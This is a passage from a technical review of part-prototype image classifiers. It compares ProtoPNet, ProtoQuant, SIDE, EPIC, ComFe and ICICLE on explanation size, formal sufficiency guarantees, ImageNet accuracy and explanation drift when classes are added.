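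The same paper compiles consistency scores for the birds, which measure, on a scale up to 100, how reliably a prototype matches the same labeled body part in different test images of its class. ProtoPNet scores 28.3, ProtoPool 35.7, ProtoTree 16.4 and ProtoPShare 9.9. The scores come from several papers, so small differences mean little, but ProtoPShare's low score fits the worry that a merged prototype has no single clear meaning.

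### When a class has too many prototypes

OPAL instead gives every class its own prototypes. Each prototype is a fixed axis of the feature space rather than a copy of a training patch, and the explanation shows the image patch where that axis has its highest value. A class's score depends only on its own axes, so there is no table of weights between classes, and the model grows only linearly with the number of classes. On the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, OPAL scored 76.1%, compared with 76.7% for the plain network.

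*OPAL* varied the number of prototypes per class and left the rest of the training unchanged. On the birds, accuracy was 81.3% with one prototype per class, 85.2% with three, 85.6% with five and 84.5% with ten. With up to five, the selected patches generally showed meaningful parts. With ten, most still did, but a few slots showed uninformative regions or background. This observation comes from printed examples, and the paper gives no count of such slots.

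The model's design may explain this. For a given overall strength of activation, OPAL computes the highest similarity to a class when all the class's slots are equally active. Concentrating that strength in one slot reduces the similarity to 45% of the maximum with five slots and 32% with ten. The slots also compete for every position in the image, which discourages two of them from peaking in the same place. Once some slots have taken the distinctive parts of a bird, any others have to peak elsewhere, possibly on a branch.

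Without the competition, the five slots of a bird class peaked at only about two different positions on average, compared with 4.9 in the full model. ProtoPNet has no such competition, and Moffett and colleagues found that its surplus prototypes often duplicate each other. Extra prototypes therefore fail differently in the two designs, but in both they lengthen the explanation without adding evidence.

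### A guarantee for a single prediction

The number of prototypes a network stores is separate from the number needed to justify one prediction. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) defines a strict standard for justifying a prediction. An abductive latent explanation is a set of similarities between patches and prototypes that is sufficient for the prediction, meaning that any input that satisfies those similarities must get the same label, whatever its other features are.

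Their example is a network with two classes, emperor penguin and royal penguin, and five prototypes.

| Prototype | Score | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal yellow crests | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The totals are 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network predicts a royal penguin. An explanation that lists only the highest score would show that the image contains a royal beak with a score of 8 and that no other prototype scores higher. If the emperor beak had scored 6 and the neck patch 7, that explanation would still be true, but the emperor total would rise to 137 and the prediction would change.

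Adding the second-highest score solves the problem. If the royal beak scores 8 and the neck patch is second with 3, no other prototype can score above 3. The worst case for the royal penguin is then that its crests score 0 and the other two prototypes score 3. The royal total would be 95 and the emperor total 81, so these two scores guarantee the prediction. The second score is evidence for the wrong class, but including it helps because it lowers the limit on the scores the explanation leaves out.

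This method adds prototypes in order of their scores until no rival class can win, even in the worst case. A second method uses geometry to bound the scores it does not list. Suppose a patch is at distance 1 from prototype A, and A is at distance 5 from prototype B. By the triangle inequality, the patch must be between 4 and 6 from B. ProtoPNet's formula then gives a score between 0.03 and 0.06, so the patch's distance from A is enough to show that it hardly resembles B.

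A third method combines a patch's distances to several prototypes. If a patch is 3 from one prototype and 4 from another, and the two prototypes are 5 apart, the patch lies where two spheres intersect. A ball of radius 2.4 contains that intersection, a tighter limit than the sphere of radius 3 alone. Distances to more prototypes can shrink the ball further.

Both geometric methods add pairs of a patch and a prototype until the pairs guarantee the prediction, then remove any that turn out to be unnecessary. None of the remaining pairs can be dropped without losing the guarantee, but a different, smaller set might exist.

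### How large the guaranteed explanations are

Soria and colleagues trained one ProtoPNet on each of seven datasets, starting with ten prototypes per class. The table gives the average size of an explanation for correct and incorrect predictions. The first method counts prototypes, while the triangle method counts pairs of a patch and a prototype, so their figures are not directly comparable.

| Dataset | Prototypes, correct | Prototypes, incorrect | Pairs, correct | Pairs, incorrect | All possible pairs |
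|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 8.8 | none sampled | 6.2 | none sampled | 1,600 |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.9 | 61.9 | 6.6 | 19.4 | 100 |
| CIFAR-100 | 867.6 | 940.8 | 276.7 | 394.3 | 1,000 |
| Oxford Flowers | 193.6 | 525.5 | 394.8 | 973.5 | 16,320 |
| Oxford Pet | 67.9 | 122.8 | 748.9 | 18,130 | 18,130 |
| Stanford Cars | 12.3 | 140.6 | 992.1 | 31,634 | 96,040 |
| CUB-200-2011 | 217.0 | 352.0 | 670.9 | 98,000 | 98,000 |

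Only the digits need fewer than ten prototypes on average. A correct bird prediction needs 217, and even the triangle method requires 671 pairs. Incorrect predictions need more, presumably because the winning class often has only a small lead, which leaves less room for unknown scores. For birds and pets, the triangle method could not guarantee an incorrect prediction without listing every pair. (The paper's text makes the same claim for flowers, but the 973.5 pairs in its own table are only 6% of the total.)

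Ten scores are not enough to guarantee a prediction, even though each species has only ten prototypes. In an ideal ProtoPNet, they could be. Suppose each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for all others, and the ten highest scores all belong to the predicted species. That species' total is then at least ten times the lowest of those scores. No other species can have a higher total, because its ten prototypes each score no higher than that lowest score.

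In this ideal case, a list gets longer than ten only when prototypes of other species rank above some of the predicted species' own. This can easily happen, because a prototype of a spread wing will score low for a perched bird of the right species. Also, if twenty kinds of sparrow each have a prototype for a streaked breast, all twenty may score high on one photograph. Real networks also have some remaining weights between prototypes and other species, which make the list longer still. The size of a guaranteed explanation therefore depends partly on how much each class varies and how many parts the classes share.

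If so, sharing prototypes should help, and some evidence suggests that it does. In their 2026 extension of the method, Soria and colleagues trained several designs on the bird data and counted the prototypes needed for a guarantee.

| Model | Accuracy | Prototypes needed (mean ± spread) |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9% | 314 ± 218 |
| Gaussian ProtoPNet | 81.4% | 95 ± 211 |
| ProtoPool | 82.5% | 67 ± 44 |
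| TesNet | 86.8% | 58 ± 156 |
| PIP-Net | 82.7% | 18 ± 38 |

A ProtoPool explanation needs 67 prototypes, which is about a fifth as many as ProtoPNet needs but about 30% of ProtoPool's whole pool. TesNet shortens explanations without sharing prototypes between classes. It has 2,000 class-specific prototypes, but an explanation needs only 58 on average. TesNet compares angles instead of distances and keeps the prototypes of different classes in separate parts of the feature space. PIP-Net, which allows no negative weights and sets most weights to zero, needs the fewest prototypes.

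### Do ordinary top-ten explanations mislead?

Soria and colleagues conclude from their averages that nearly all original ProtoPNet explanations are "misleading, or optimistic". This claim goes further than the evidence.

Correct predictions on the cars need 12.3 prototypes on average, but most of these predictions could still need ten or fewer. For example, the average would be the same if 95 out of 100 photographs needed five prototypes each and the other five needed 151 each. Neither paper reports the share of images for which ten are enough.

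If the spread of 218 in the 2026 figures for the birds is a standard deviation, at least 66% of the photographs needed more than ten prototypes. This follows from Cantelli's inequality, which limits how much of a distribution can lie far below its mean. On that assumption, the conclusion holds for most explanations of the bird photographs, although "nearly all" remains unproven. For TesNet and PIP-Net, the spread is more than twice the mean, so the same calculation gives no useful limit, and a typical image may need far fewer prototypes than the average.

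The worst-case scores may also never occur in a real photograph. The methods consider every combination of scores within the limits, including the one where all the unlisted prototypes of a rival species reach the maximum and all those of the predicted species drop to the minimum. The second penguin in the example is likewise a list of five numbers, and nobody has shown a picture that produces it. A successful check proves that an explanation is sufficient, but a failed check leaves open whether any real image would fit the explanation and get a different label.

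Whether an incomplete explanation misleads also depends on what it claims. Soria and colleagues treat a top-ten list as a rule that any image with these ten scores and no higher ones belongs to this class. Chen and colleagues present their woodpecker example as an account of one photograph and show the totals for the two species next to it. The totals show which species scored higher, so a reader who takes the matching head as one contribution to the larger total is not misled. A reader would be wrong to conclude that this head always means a red-bellied woodpecker, but the figure includes no warning against that.

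### Whether a guarantee is the right standard

It is reasonable to demand a guarantee where a wrong label could do serious harm and someone has to audit the model. A reader of the woodpecker explanation cannot tell whether the rows missing from the figure could have changed the result, but a sufficient explanation rules that out. The simplest method is fast, taking about one second per bird photograph for ProtoPNet, while the method with intersecting spheres took 41 minutes on average.

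A list of 217 prototypes is useless to a human reader, and Soria and colleagues acknowledge that explanations of this size are arguably not interpretable. They regard the size as a finding about the networks, which is fair, since the ideal ProtoPNet described above would need no more than ten prototypes.

Like the projection theorem, the guarantee concerns only feature space, so it would hold even if none of the listed patches looked like their prototypes. If people can't recognize the matches, a complete list may be less informative than a short list of matches they can recognize.

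The size of the list might be more useful than its contents, because a long list could be a sign that a prediction is wrong. With the first method, this signal is weak for birds, because the averages of 217 and 352 are 135 apart, while individual images in the 2026 test varied by 218. The triangle method appeared to separate correct and incorrect bird predictions completely in 2025, with 671 pairs for correct ones and all 98,000 for incorrect ones. But the overall average for ProtoPNet in the 2026 test was 1,950 pairs. At that model's error rate of 16%, the average would have been above 15,000 if incorrect predictions had needed every pair. Either they no longer needed every pair or the sample contained very few of them, so the signal should be tested again.

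An explanation that guarantees the prediction can be short if the model is built for it. PIP-Net's average of 18 prototypes is a lot to look at, but a person could do it. In the version of ProtoTree that makes yes-or-no decisions, at most nine comparisons are enough, because any photograph that gives the same answers along a path ends at the same species. Some of those nine may only show that a part is missing.

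## ProtoQuant on ImageNet: prototypes for 1,000 classes

Almost all the evidence so far comes from datasets with 200 classes or fewer. The standard larger test is the 1,000-class version of ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training photographs. ProtoPNet appeared in 2019, but the first part-prototype models with competitive results on ImageNet came in 2024.

### Why the method stayed at about 200 classes

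Mannix, Hodgkinson and Bondell (2024) observe in *ComFe* that most papers in the field tested only on birds, cars and pets, and tuned the training settings separately for each dataset. Prototype models have more settings than a plain network because their training combines several losses. *OPAL* attributes the extra losses to the feature space shifting as training adjusts the backbone, which leads researchers to add terms that keep the prototypes near the data and apart from each other. The right balance between those terms differs between datasets, and each trial run on ImageNet processes over 200 times as many photographs as a run on CUB-200-2011.

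Retraining the backbone also takes a lot of memory. Mannix and colleagues measured 42 gigabytes for PIP-Net on the bird photographs, with a small backbone and 64 images at a time. A ProtoPNet with ten prototypes per class would also compute more distances per photograph, 490,000 for 1,000 classes compared with 98,000 for the birds.

The older datasets also suit the method. Every bird has a head, wings and a tail, so ten prototypes can cover most of what a species looks like. ImageNet's classes include daisies, hats, clocks and picket fences, which have no parts in common, and even two hats may share very little. Images within a class therefore vary more, yet some classes, such as the several kinds of snakes, look alike. A model needs prototypes that cover very different objects and prototypes that distinguish similar classes.

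Most models that scaled to ImageNet avoid the training problem by using a frozen backbone. *OPAL* instead describes a way to train the backbone in a single stage without extra losses.

### How ProtoQuant learns and uses its codebook

*ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) starts from a trained classifier and replaces only its head, the last step, which turns features into class scores. The new head compares the patches of a photograph with the vectors of a shared codebook. These vectors, called codes, serve as the prototypes.

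The first training stage builds the codebook without using any class labels. It assigns each patch z to the code that points in the most similar direction, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them:

q(z) = the k for which cos(z, c_k) is largest

It then moves the codes to reduce the average squared distance between the N patches and their assigned codes:

L = (1/N) Σ ‖z − c_q(z)‖²

If the assignments stayed fixed, this loss would be lowest with each code at the average of the patch vectors assigned to it. Learning the codebook is therefore a kind of clustering, and the patch vectors never change during it. But the codes will describe whatever is common in the photographs, which may include grass and sky, and the loss does not favor codes that separate one class from another.

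The second stage keeps the backbone and the codes fixed and learns the class weights. For each patch, a softmax turns the cosines into matching scores that add up to 1 over all codes:

p(m) = exp(cos(z, c_m) / α) / Σ exp(cos(z, c_j) / α), with the sum over all codes j

The paper's formula multiplies the cosines by α, but according to its appendix, smaller values of α make the match sharper, which is true only if the cosines are divided by α. The appendix sets α to 0.1. Suppose a patch has cosines of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 with three codes. With the cosines divided by 0.1, the matching scores are 88%, 12% and less than 0.1%, so the patch counts mostly toward one code.

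The rest works much like ProtoPNet. The presence score s_m of a code is its highest matching score over all patches, and the total for class k is a weighted sum of the presence scores:

s_m = max p(m) over all patches

y_k = Σ W_km · s_m, with every weight W_km at or above zero

No weight is negative, so an explanation contains only evidence for a class. The reader sees each code as a row of the training patches nearest to it. A single row in the printed explanation for a daisy can contain patches from several classes.

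Because of the softmax, the ratio between two codes' scores depends only on the difference between their cosines, so cosines of 0.5 and 0.3 give the same ratio as 0.9 and 0.7. A high score shows that a patch is closer to one code than to the others, but the patch may not be very close to any of them. The score also depends on the size of the codebook. If a patch has a cosine of 1 with one code and 0 with all the others, it scores 0.88 with 3,000 codes but only 0.69 with 10,000.

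### Accuracy on ImageNet

The obvious comparison is with InfoDisent, an earlier model for frozen backbones that Struski, Rymarczyk and Tabor (2024) presented as the first to bring part-prototypes to ImageNet. InfoDisent rotates the feature space, which leaves all distances and angles unchanged, and uses each coordinate (or channel) of the rotated vectors as a prototype instead of having a codebook. For each channel, it adds the highest positive value in the image to the lowest negative one, then uses a table of non-negative weights to turn the results into class totals. Training adjusts the rotation and the weights together, which pushes each channel to respond to one kind of feature.

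| Backbone | Plain network | ProtoQuant | InfoDisent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.85% | 77.86% | 67.80% |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 84.14% | 82.87% | 82.80% |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.70% | 80.13% | 79.20% |

ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Large are convolutional networks, while ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which splits an image into small squares and mixes information among all of them. ProtoQuant scores 3.0, 1.3 and 0.6 points lower than the plain networks. Its advantage over InfoDisent is large only with ResNet-50. With ConvNeXt-Large, the 0.07-point difference is smaller than the 0.3-point variation between training runs that Janusz and colleagues report.

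ViT-B/16 normally classifies from a separate summary vector, which has no location in the image, so Janusz and colleagues used a version fine-tuned to classify from the average of its patches. This change alone lowered accuracy from 81.07% to 80.70%, before any prototypes were added. With prototypes, accuracy is 0.9 points below that of the original transformer.

### The cost in codes per class

Janusz and colleagues examined how many codes a prediction relies on, which the accuracy figures do not measure. They used CUB-200-2011 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, a small backbone that scores 88.4% without prototypes.

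Codebook size made little difference to accuracy, which was 86.0% with 500 codes, 87.7% with 4,000 and 87.4% with 128,000. The paper suggests that extra codes eventually capture peculiarities of single photographs.

The number of codes each class may use matters much more. Janusz and colleagues took a model with 3,000 codes, kept only the highest weights for each class and set the rest to zero. They did this once with the codes unchanged and once with fine-tuning after the pruning.

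| Codes allowed per class | Accuracy, frozen codes | Accuracy, fine-tuned after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,000 | 87.76% | not reported |
| 50 | 85.12% | not reported |
| 20 | 77.48% | not reported |
| 10 | 67.21% | 86.07% |
| 5 | 56.14% | 78.24% |
| 1 | 31.26% | 42.03% |

With frozen codes, a list of ten leaves out information the network needs to classify many birds correctly. Even using 50 codes per class lowers accuracy by 2.6 points. The paper attributes this to frozen features spreading the information that separates classes over many codes, which is consistent with how the first stage learns the codes. If two species of sparrow have similar streaked breasts, clustering may give both breasts the same code, and the network then has to tell the species apart by combining many small differences elsewhere.

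Fine-tuning brings the ten-code model back to within 1.7 points of the full model. The first stage places the codes at the centers of groups of real patches, which is why the paper claims they represent the training data faithfully. Fine-tuning then moves them to wherever they best separate the classes, so the patches nearest to a code may no longer be typical of any group. The paper does not measure how far the codes move.

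A readable ProtoQuant explanation is therefore about as long as ProtoPNet's, with ten prototypes per class. In the bird model, sharing codes between species does little to reduce the number of codes. Ten codes for each of 200 species make 2,000 links between codes and species, and the fine-tuned model has 1,498 codes, so each code is linked to at most 1.3 species on average.

The paper's rule of thumb for codebook size is also ten codes per class. For ImageNet, this would give 10,000 codes, as many prototypes as a ProtoPNet would store for 1,000 classes. Freezing the backbone makes such a model practical to train, but it doesn't reduce the time a person would need to check it. Janusz and colleagues ran the pruning test only on birds, so the accuracy of ProtoQuant on ImageNet with ten codes per class is unknown.

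### Short explanations on ImageNet

*SIDE* (Dubovik, Struski and colleagues, 2025) shows that short explanations are possible at this scale with a different model. It extends InfoDisent, whose predictions draw on every channel. With Swin, a vision transformer, that means 768 channels, fewer than one per class. In one published example, InfoDisent's four strongest prototypes supplied only 30% of the class total.

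SIDE adds a small trainable layer that turns the backbone's channels into a larger number of prototypes. It then shortens the explanations in four stages:

1. Train the added layer and the class weights with a loss that gives less importance to classes the model has already ruled out. Any weight that falls to zero stays there, and many do.
2. Keep only the largest weights, ten per class on average, and delete the rest.
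3. Fine-tune the model with the remaining weights.
4. Train further with a penalty that applies when a wrong class gets a probability above 50% or when the right class does not.

The resulting model scored 82.6% on ImageNet with an average of 8.6 prototypes per prediction, and a stricter version with 6.9 scored 81.6%. The plain network scored 83.4% and InfoDisent 81.4%. As in ProtoQuant, accuracy dropped steeply after pruning and recovered with fine-tuning.

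On the bird photographs, SIDE needed 6.3 prototypes per prediction and scored only 0.5 points below a plain ResNet-50. *OPAL* argues that prototypes on a frozen backbone can be no better than the features the backbone has already learned. That limit is real, but SIDE's backbone is frozen too, so its results suggest that the limit is not why ProtoQuant's unpruned explanations are long. The two methods also differ in their training: SIDE uses class labels to train its prototypes from the start, whereas ProtoQuant gets its codes from unlabeled clustering.

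SIDE also replaces the softmax over classes with a separate probability for each class. In a softmax, a class can reach a high probability merely because the other classes score low. In SIDE, a class's probability depends only on the few prototypes linked to it, so the listed prototypes account for all of it. For a photograph of a rock python, SIDE gave substantial probabilities to several kinds of snake, while InfoDisent gave nearly all the probability to one. If several classes pass 50%, the explanation grows longer because it includes the prototypes of each, which is reasonable for an ambiguous picture. The explanation still does not show why the remaining classes scored low.

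The short lists depend on classes sharing many prototypes. The ImageNet model has 1,340 prototypes and about 10,000 links between prototypes and classes, so each prototype serves about seven classes on average. One prototype for the class "picket fence" responds to isolated upright shapes, and its pictures range from thick pillars to mushroom stems. Someone who sees all the pictures can guess that the shape matters, but a picture of a mushroom alone would be a baffling explanation for why the model called something a fence.

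### Explaining a classifier without changing it

Another group of methods loses no accuracy because the predictions stay the same. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) splits the class weights of a trained network into part-prototypes that together reproduce the original weights. *EPIC* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the coordinates of the feature space.

EPIC multiplies every patch vector by an invertible matrix U and the class weights by the inverse of U. The network averages the patch vectors before it applies the class weights. Averaging the vectors after multiplying them by U gives the same result as multiplying their average by U, so the two changes cancel out. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet is 80.8% with or without EPIC.

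EPIC trains U so that each channel stands out in the patch where its value is highest. It measures this by dividing that value by the length of the patch vector. For the two-channel vector (3, 4), the length is 5 and the second channel's ratio is 0.8. Rotating the vector to (0, 5) raises the ratio to 1, because only that channel is then active. Training starts with the 100 images that activate each channel most strongly and gradually narrows them down to the five shown to the reader. On ImageNet, training takes up to 16 hours on one graphics card.

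EPIC's unchanged accuracy doesn't measure how complete its explanations are. A ResNet-50 prediction is still a sum over 2,048 channels, with positive and negative weights, and EPIC shows only the few that contribute most in favor of the predicted class. ProtoQuant with frozen codes lost 20 points of accuracy on the birds when limited to ten codes per class. EPIC doesn't classify with only the channels it displays, so its accuracy would be the same even if those channels were too few to classify well.

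These explanations gave people only a little information about the model's prediction. In a test with 60 participants per method, people saw an ImageNet photograph with explanations for the model's two highest-scoring classes, and had to pick the class the model had chosen. They were right 57% of the time with EPIC and 59% with InfoDisent, compared with 50% for guessing.

### ComFe and stronger backbones

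ComFe uses a frozen backbone from DINOv2, a family of vision transformers trained on a large image collection without class labels. A small transformer on top of the backbone condenses the hundreds of patches in an image into five vectors, which Mannix and colleagues call component features. In bird photographs, these usually correspond to the head, the wings and tail, the body, and two areas of background. ComFe then compares the five vectors with its stored prototypes. For ImageNet, it has 3,000 class prototypes, three for each class, and another 3,000 for background.

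ComFe scored 83.0%, 85.6% and 86.7% on ImageNet with three sizes of frozen backbone. A standard linear head on the same backbones scored 81.1%, 84.5% and 86.3%. Mannix and colleagues used the same settings for every dataset, except that they used larger batches and fewer passes through the data for ImageNet. Training on the bird images with the largest backbone took 5 gigabytes of memory.

These results show that a prototype model can outperform a plain linear head at this scale, though the prototypes may not be the reason. The smallest version of the added transformer has 8 million parameters, in addition to the backbone's 21 million, and the linear head has nothing comparable. The step from patches to component features adds another computation that the explanation does not cover.

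On bird images, ComFe tended to treat the head as uninformative because one of its background prototypes had come to represent the heads of many species. For ProtoPNet, however, the head was the strongest evidence for the red-bellied woodpecker. Both models classify birds well, so a convincing explanation from one model does not reliably show what another model uses.

### Whether the prototypes are real training patches

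After projection, a ProtoPNet prototype is identical to one training patch. None of the models in the following table stores such a copy. The table lists the highest ImageNet accuracy that each paper reports. The backbones differ, so these accuracies cannot be used to rank the methods.

| Model | Stored prototype | Pictures shown to the reader | Accuracy (plain network) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoQuant | Learned vector | Nearest training patches | 82.9% (84.1%) |
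| ComFe | Learned vector | Nearest component features in training images | 86.7% (86.3%) |
| InfoDisent | Channel | Training images with the highest values | 83.3% (83.4%) |
| SIDE | Channel | Training patches with the highest values | 82.6% (83.4%) |
| EPIC | Channel | Training images with the highest total values | 84.4% (84.4%) |

The pictures are real, but the network compares the new image with the codes, not with the pictures. Suppose a patch of a new photograph and the displayed training patch each have a cosine of 0.8 with the same ProtoQuant code, which puts each about 37 degrees from it. If they lie on opposite sides of the code, they are 74 degrees apart, and the cosine between them is only 0.28. The explanation would still present them as a match. Showing several training patches for each code reduces this risk, because a reader can look for what they have in common. Printing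 the cosine between the code and each displayed patch would also help.

*ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, May 2026) needs no training images. Like EPIC, it leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged, but it uses an image generator to make pictures that activate each channel. This is useful where the training data are confidential, such as medical records. But a generated picture is no evidence that the training data contained anything like it. For each channel, ProDG starts its search from the name of an ImageNet class and penalizes moving far from that name, so the pictures partly reflect how the generator depicts the class. Li and colleagues raised the same objection to activation maximization in 2017.

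In ProDG's own test, participants picked the right explanation 73% of the time. But the wrong option came from randomly chosen classes, whereas the studies of EPIC and InfoDisent used the model's second choice, which is usually harder to rule out.

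## ICICLE: what happens to explanations when classes are added

The models described so far learn all their classes at once. A bird classifier already in use may later need to cover new species, or to learn from new photographs of species it already covers. Either addition can change the explanation for an old photograph.

### Three ways an old explanation can change

Suppose a model has two classes with one prototype each, A at (0, 0) and B at (4, 0), and the backbone maps a photograph to (1.5, 0). The squared distances are 2.25 and 6.25, so the softmax function gives class A a probability of 98%.

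A class C is now added, with a prototype at (2, 0). The photograph's squared distance from it is only 0.25, so C gets 88% and A gets 12%. The photograph resembles A as much as before, but C is a closer match. The tern prototype had the same effect on the sparrow in the first such example.

Adding data to an existing class works differently because it can move the class's prototype. Suppose prototype A is the average of its class's training images, and an equal number of new images arrive, centered on (0, 3). The average moves to (0, 1.5), which doubles the photograph's squared distance to A from 2.25 to 4.5. If the model contains only A and B, A still wins, but with 85%. A ProtoPNet prototype is a single patch rather than an average, so new images don't shift it in this way, although a new round of training and projection might select a different patch.

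Retraining the backbone can move the representation of every image patch at once. After projection, a ProtoPNet prototype coincides with the patch it came from, and their similarity score is 9.21 if ε is 0.0001. If retraining then moves the patch by 1 in each of two coordinates while the stored prototype does not move, the squared distance becomes 2 and the score falls to 0.41. The patch and the prototype still come from the same pixels, so a person would see a perfect match despite the low score.

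A frozen backbone prevents this last kind of change because its features stay fixed, but a new class can still score highest and a class average can still shift.

### Why one average can represent a class badly

In the example, class A ends up with one group of images around (0, 0) and another around (0, 3). Its prototype, the average of all its images, lies between the two groups, where there may be no images. A typical image at (0, 0) is at a squared distance of 2.25 from that prototype but only 1 from a rival class's prototype at (1, 0), so it would be assigned to the rival class. The picture shown to the reader may also be unrepresentative, because the real image closest to the average may be an odd one that belongs to neither group. Two prototypes, one per group, would solve both problems.

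Vasilakakis and Iakovidis (2026), in *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules*, use between 5 and 15 prototypes per class for this reason. They classify endoscopy images with a frozen backbone and pool several kinds of abnormality into one class, so that class varies a lot internally. When the backbone's pretraining used endoscopy images, their method came within a few points of standard classifiers trained on the same features. Their set of classes was fixed, so the results don't show how adding classes affects such prototypes.

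### Prototypes near and far from the boundary

The position of a prototype within its class also affects the explanation. In the earlier example, the class boundary runs halfway between A and B, at a first coordinate of 2. *Learning Support and Trivial Prototypes for Interpretable Image Classification* uses opposite losses to train support prototypes, which lie close to such boundaries, and trivial prototypes, which lie far from them. For every two classes, one loss makes the least similar pair of support prototypes more similar, and the other makes the most similar pair of trivial prototypes less similar.

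The losses had the intended effect. With a VGG-19 backbone, the average cosine distance between prototypes of different bird species was 0.73 for the support set and 1.00 for the trivial set. A distance of 1 means two vectors are at right angles.

When the researchers trained both sets on five similar-looking species, the support prototypes showed heads and bellies, while some trivial prototypes of the Laysan and sooty albatrosses showed the surface of the sea. The sea makes it easy to tell an albatross from a blackbird, but it doesn't help tell the two albatrosses apart. A prototype that has to stay close to a competing species is more likely to show a detail of the bird.

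Across all 200 species, the measured difference is smaller than it looks in these pictures. For the support set, the average activation outside the bird was 29% of the average inside it, compared with 34% for the trivial set. But the share of the total activation within the bird's outline was almost the same, at 63.9% for the support set and 63.1% for the trivial set.

The full model adds the total scores from the support and trivial prototypes. For a photograph of a parakeet auklet, the support prototypes contributed 22.9 points, with strong matches on the beak and belly. The trivial prototypes contributed 20.3, with matches on the neck and underside. The support prototypes are more useful for borderline photographs, but by design they resemble parts of other species, so a reader may struggle to see why a match counts for one species and not another.

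Support prototypes also depend on which classes the model contains. Suppose class A has a support prototype at (1.8, 0), just inside its boundary with B. If class C is then added, a typical image of C at (2, 0) scores 3.3 against that prototype, but only 0.2 against A's prototype at (0, 0). The support prototype now gives strong evidence for the wrong class. The paper tested only fixed sets of classes, but this example suggests that support prototypes would need revision more often than trivial ones.

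### How ICICLE adds new species

In *ICICLE*, Rymarczyk, van de Weijer and colleagues (2023) studied what happens to a ProtoPNet that learns its classes in stages. They use the term "interpretability concept drift" for a change in what an old prototype responds to, and they designed ICICLE to limit this drift.

The ICICLE paper divides the 200 bird species into 4, 10 or 20 groups, called tasks. The network learns one task at a time and may not keep photographs from earlier ones. This restriction, known as exemplar-free learning, is meant for cases where privacy or limited memory rules out storing old data. It is awkward for a prototype model because the network can't project an old prototype onto its species' photographs again after the backbone has changed. Showing a reader where the prototype came from also requires at least a crop of one old photograph.

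ICICLE has one backbone, which continues to learn, and a separate set of prototypes for each task, ten per species. Each prototype's class weights stay fixed at 1 for its own species and 0 for all others, because the usual last training stage would need photographs of every species.

The drift measure compares the activation map of one prototype on one image before and after the network learns a new task:

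drift = average over all patches of |score before − score after|

The drift alone does not show whether the best match has survived. If one of 49 patch scores falls from 9.21 to 0.41 and the others stay the same, the drift is 8.8 / 49, or 0.18. The drift is also 0.18 if every score changes by 0.18 in the same direction, but then the map keeps its shape.

During training, ICICLE penalizes the same difference, but only where the old prototype matches best:

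penalty = sum over all patches of S · |score before − score after|

S is 1 for the patches most similar to the old prototype and 0 for the rest. Accuracy was highest when the penalty covered only the most similar of the 49 patches. The penalty uses photographs from the new task because no others are available. If none of the new species has anything like a cardinal's crest, the penalty probably does little to protect a crest prototype.

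Rymarczyk and colleagues chose to preserve similarity scores because this leaves the backbone more freedom than preserving features or distances. With ProtoPNet's formula, a patch's score falls by 2.3 when its squared distance from a prototype grows from 0.01 to 0.11, but by only 0.003 when it grows from 5 to 5.1. Preserving scores therefore keeps close matches in place while letting distant patches move to suit the new species.

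The paper reports accuracy on two tests. In the task-aware test, the network receives the task number and chooses only among that task's species. In the task-agnostic test, it chooses among all the species it has learned, as it would have to in real use. With four tasks, the score penalty raised task-aware accuracy from 21.6% to 55.9%. Preserving distances instead gave 53.5%, and preserving feature vectors 50.7%.

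ICICLE also starts new prototypes near old ones. It finds the patches in the new photographs that most resemble existing prototypes, keeps half of them, groups these into clusters, and uses the cluster centers as starting points. A new species' wing prototype can then begin near the wing prototypes of earlier species and needs only small adjustments. This raised task-aware accuracy to 65.4%, while starting from patches far from the old prototypes gave 59.2%, partly because many of those patches showed background.

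The last component corrects a bias toward recent classes. As the backbone changes, scores with old prototypes fall, so the model predicts new species too often. After the final task, ICICLE adds a constant to all the class totals of each earlier task. It sets each constant so that predictions for 10% of the newest task's photographs switch to a species from that earlier task. These switches are all errors, but the added constants reduce errors on older species. In one run with four tasks, task-agnostic accuracy on the first task rose from 2.8% to 23.3%, accuracy on the last fell from 57.5% to 48.6%, and the average rose from 33.5% to 35.0%.

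The constant does not come from any prototype, so if an explanation lists only prototypes and their points, the points will no longer add up to the class total for an older species.

### How well the activation maps survive

Rymarczyk and colleagues measured how much the explanations changed by comparing the region each prototype highlights just after its own task with the region it highlights after later tasks. The overlap is the area common to both regions divided by the total area they cover together. A value of 1 means the region has not changed.

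The ICICLE paper compares ICICLE with plain fine-tuning, which includes nothing to prevent forgetting, and with three standard continual-learning methods applied to ProtoPNet. EWC penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. LwF trains the network to match its earlier version's outputs on new images, and LwM also trains it to rely on the same image regions as that version. The table shows the results with four tasks.

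| Method | Prototypes from task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICICLE | 0.705 | 0.753 | 0.742 | 0.728 |
| EWC | 0.192 | 0.481 | 0.467 | 0.334 |
| LwM | 0.332 | 0.312 | 0.322 | 0.325 |
| LwF | 0.221 | 0.193 | 0.077 | 0.188 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.115 | 0.149 | 0.260 | 0.151 |

The mean includes the first task's prototypes three times and the second task's twice, because more tasks followed them. If the old and new regions are the same size, an overlap of 0.728 means they share about 84% of their area. The shared area is 50% for EWC, the next best method, and 26% for plain fine-tuning.

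This is a large improvement, but overlap measures only where a prototype responds, not how strongly. A region drawn relative to the map's own maximum can stay in place while the score inside it falls sharply. Something like this seems to have happened in ICICLE. The heat maps of the first task's prototypes stayed mostly intact, with an overlap of 0.705, but without the correction for recent classes, the network identified only 2.8% of that task's birds when it had to choose among all 200 species.

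### Accuracy compared with joint training

The next table gives accuracy on the birds after the last task, averaged over all tasks. In joint training, the network learns all the tasks together. The row for standard methods shows the best result of EWC, LwF and LwM in each column.

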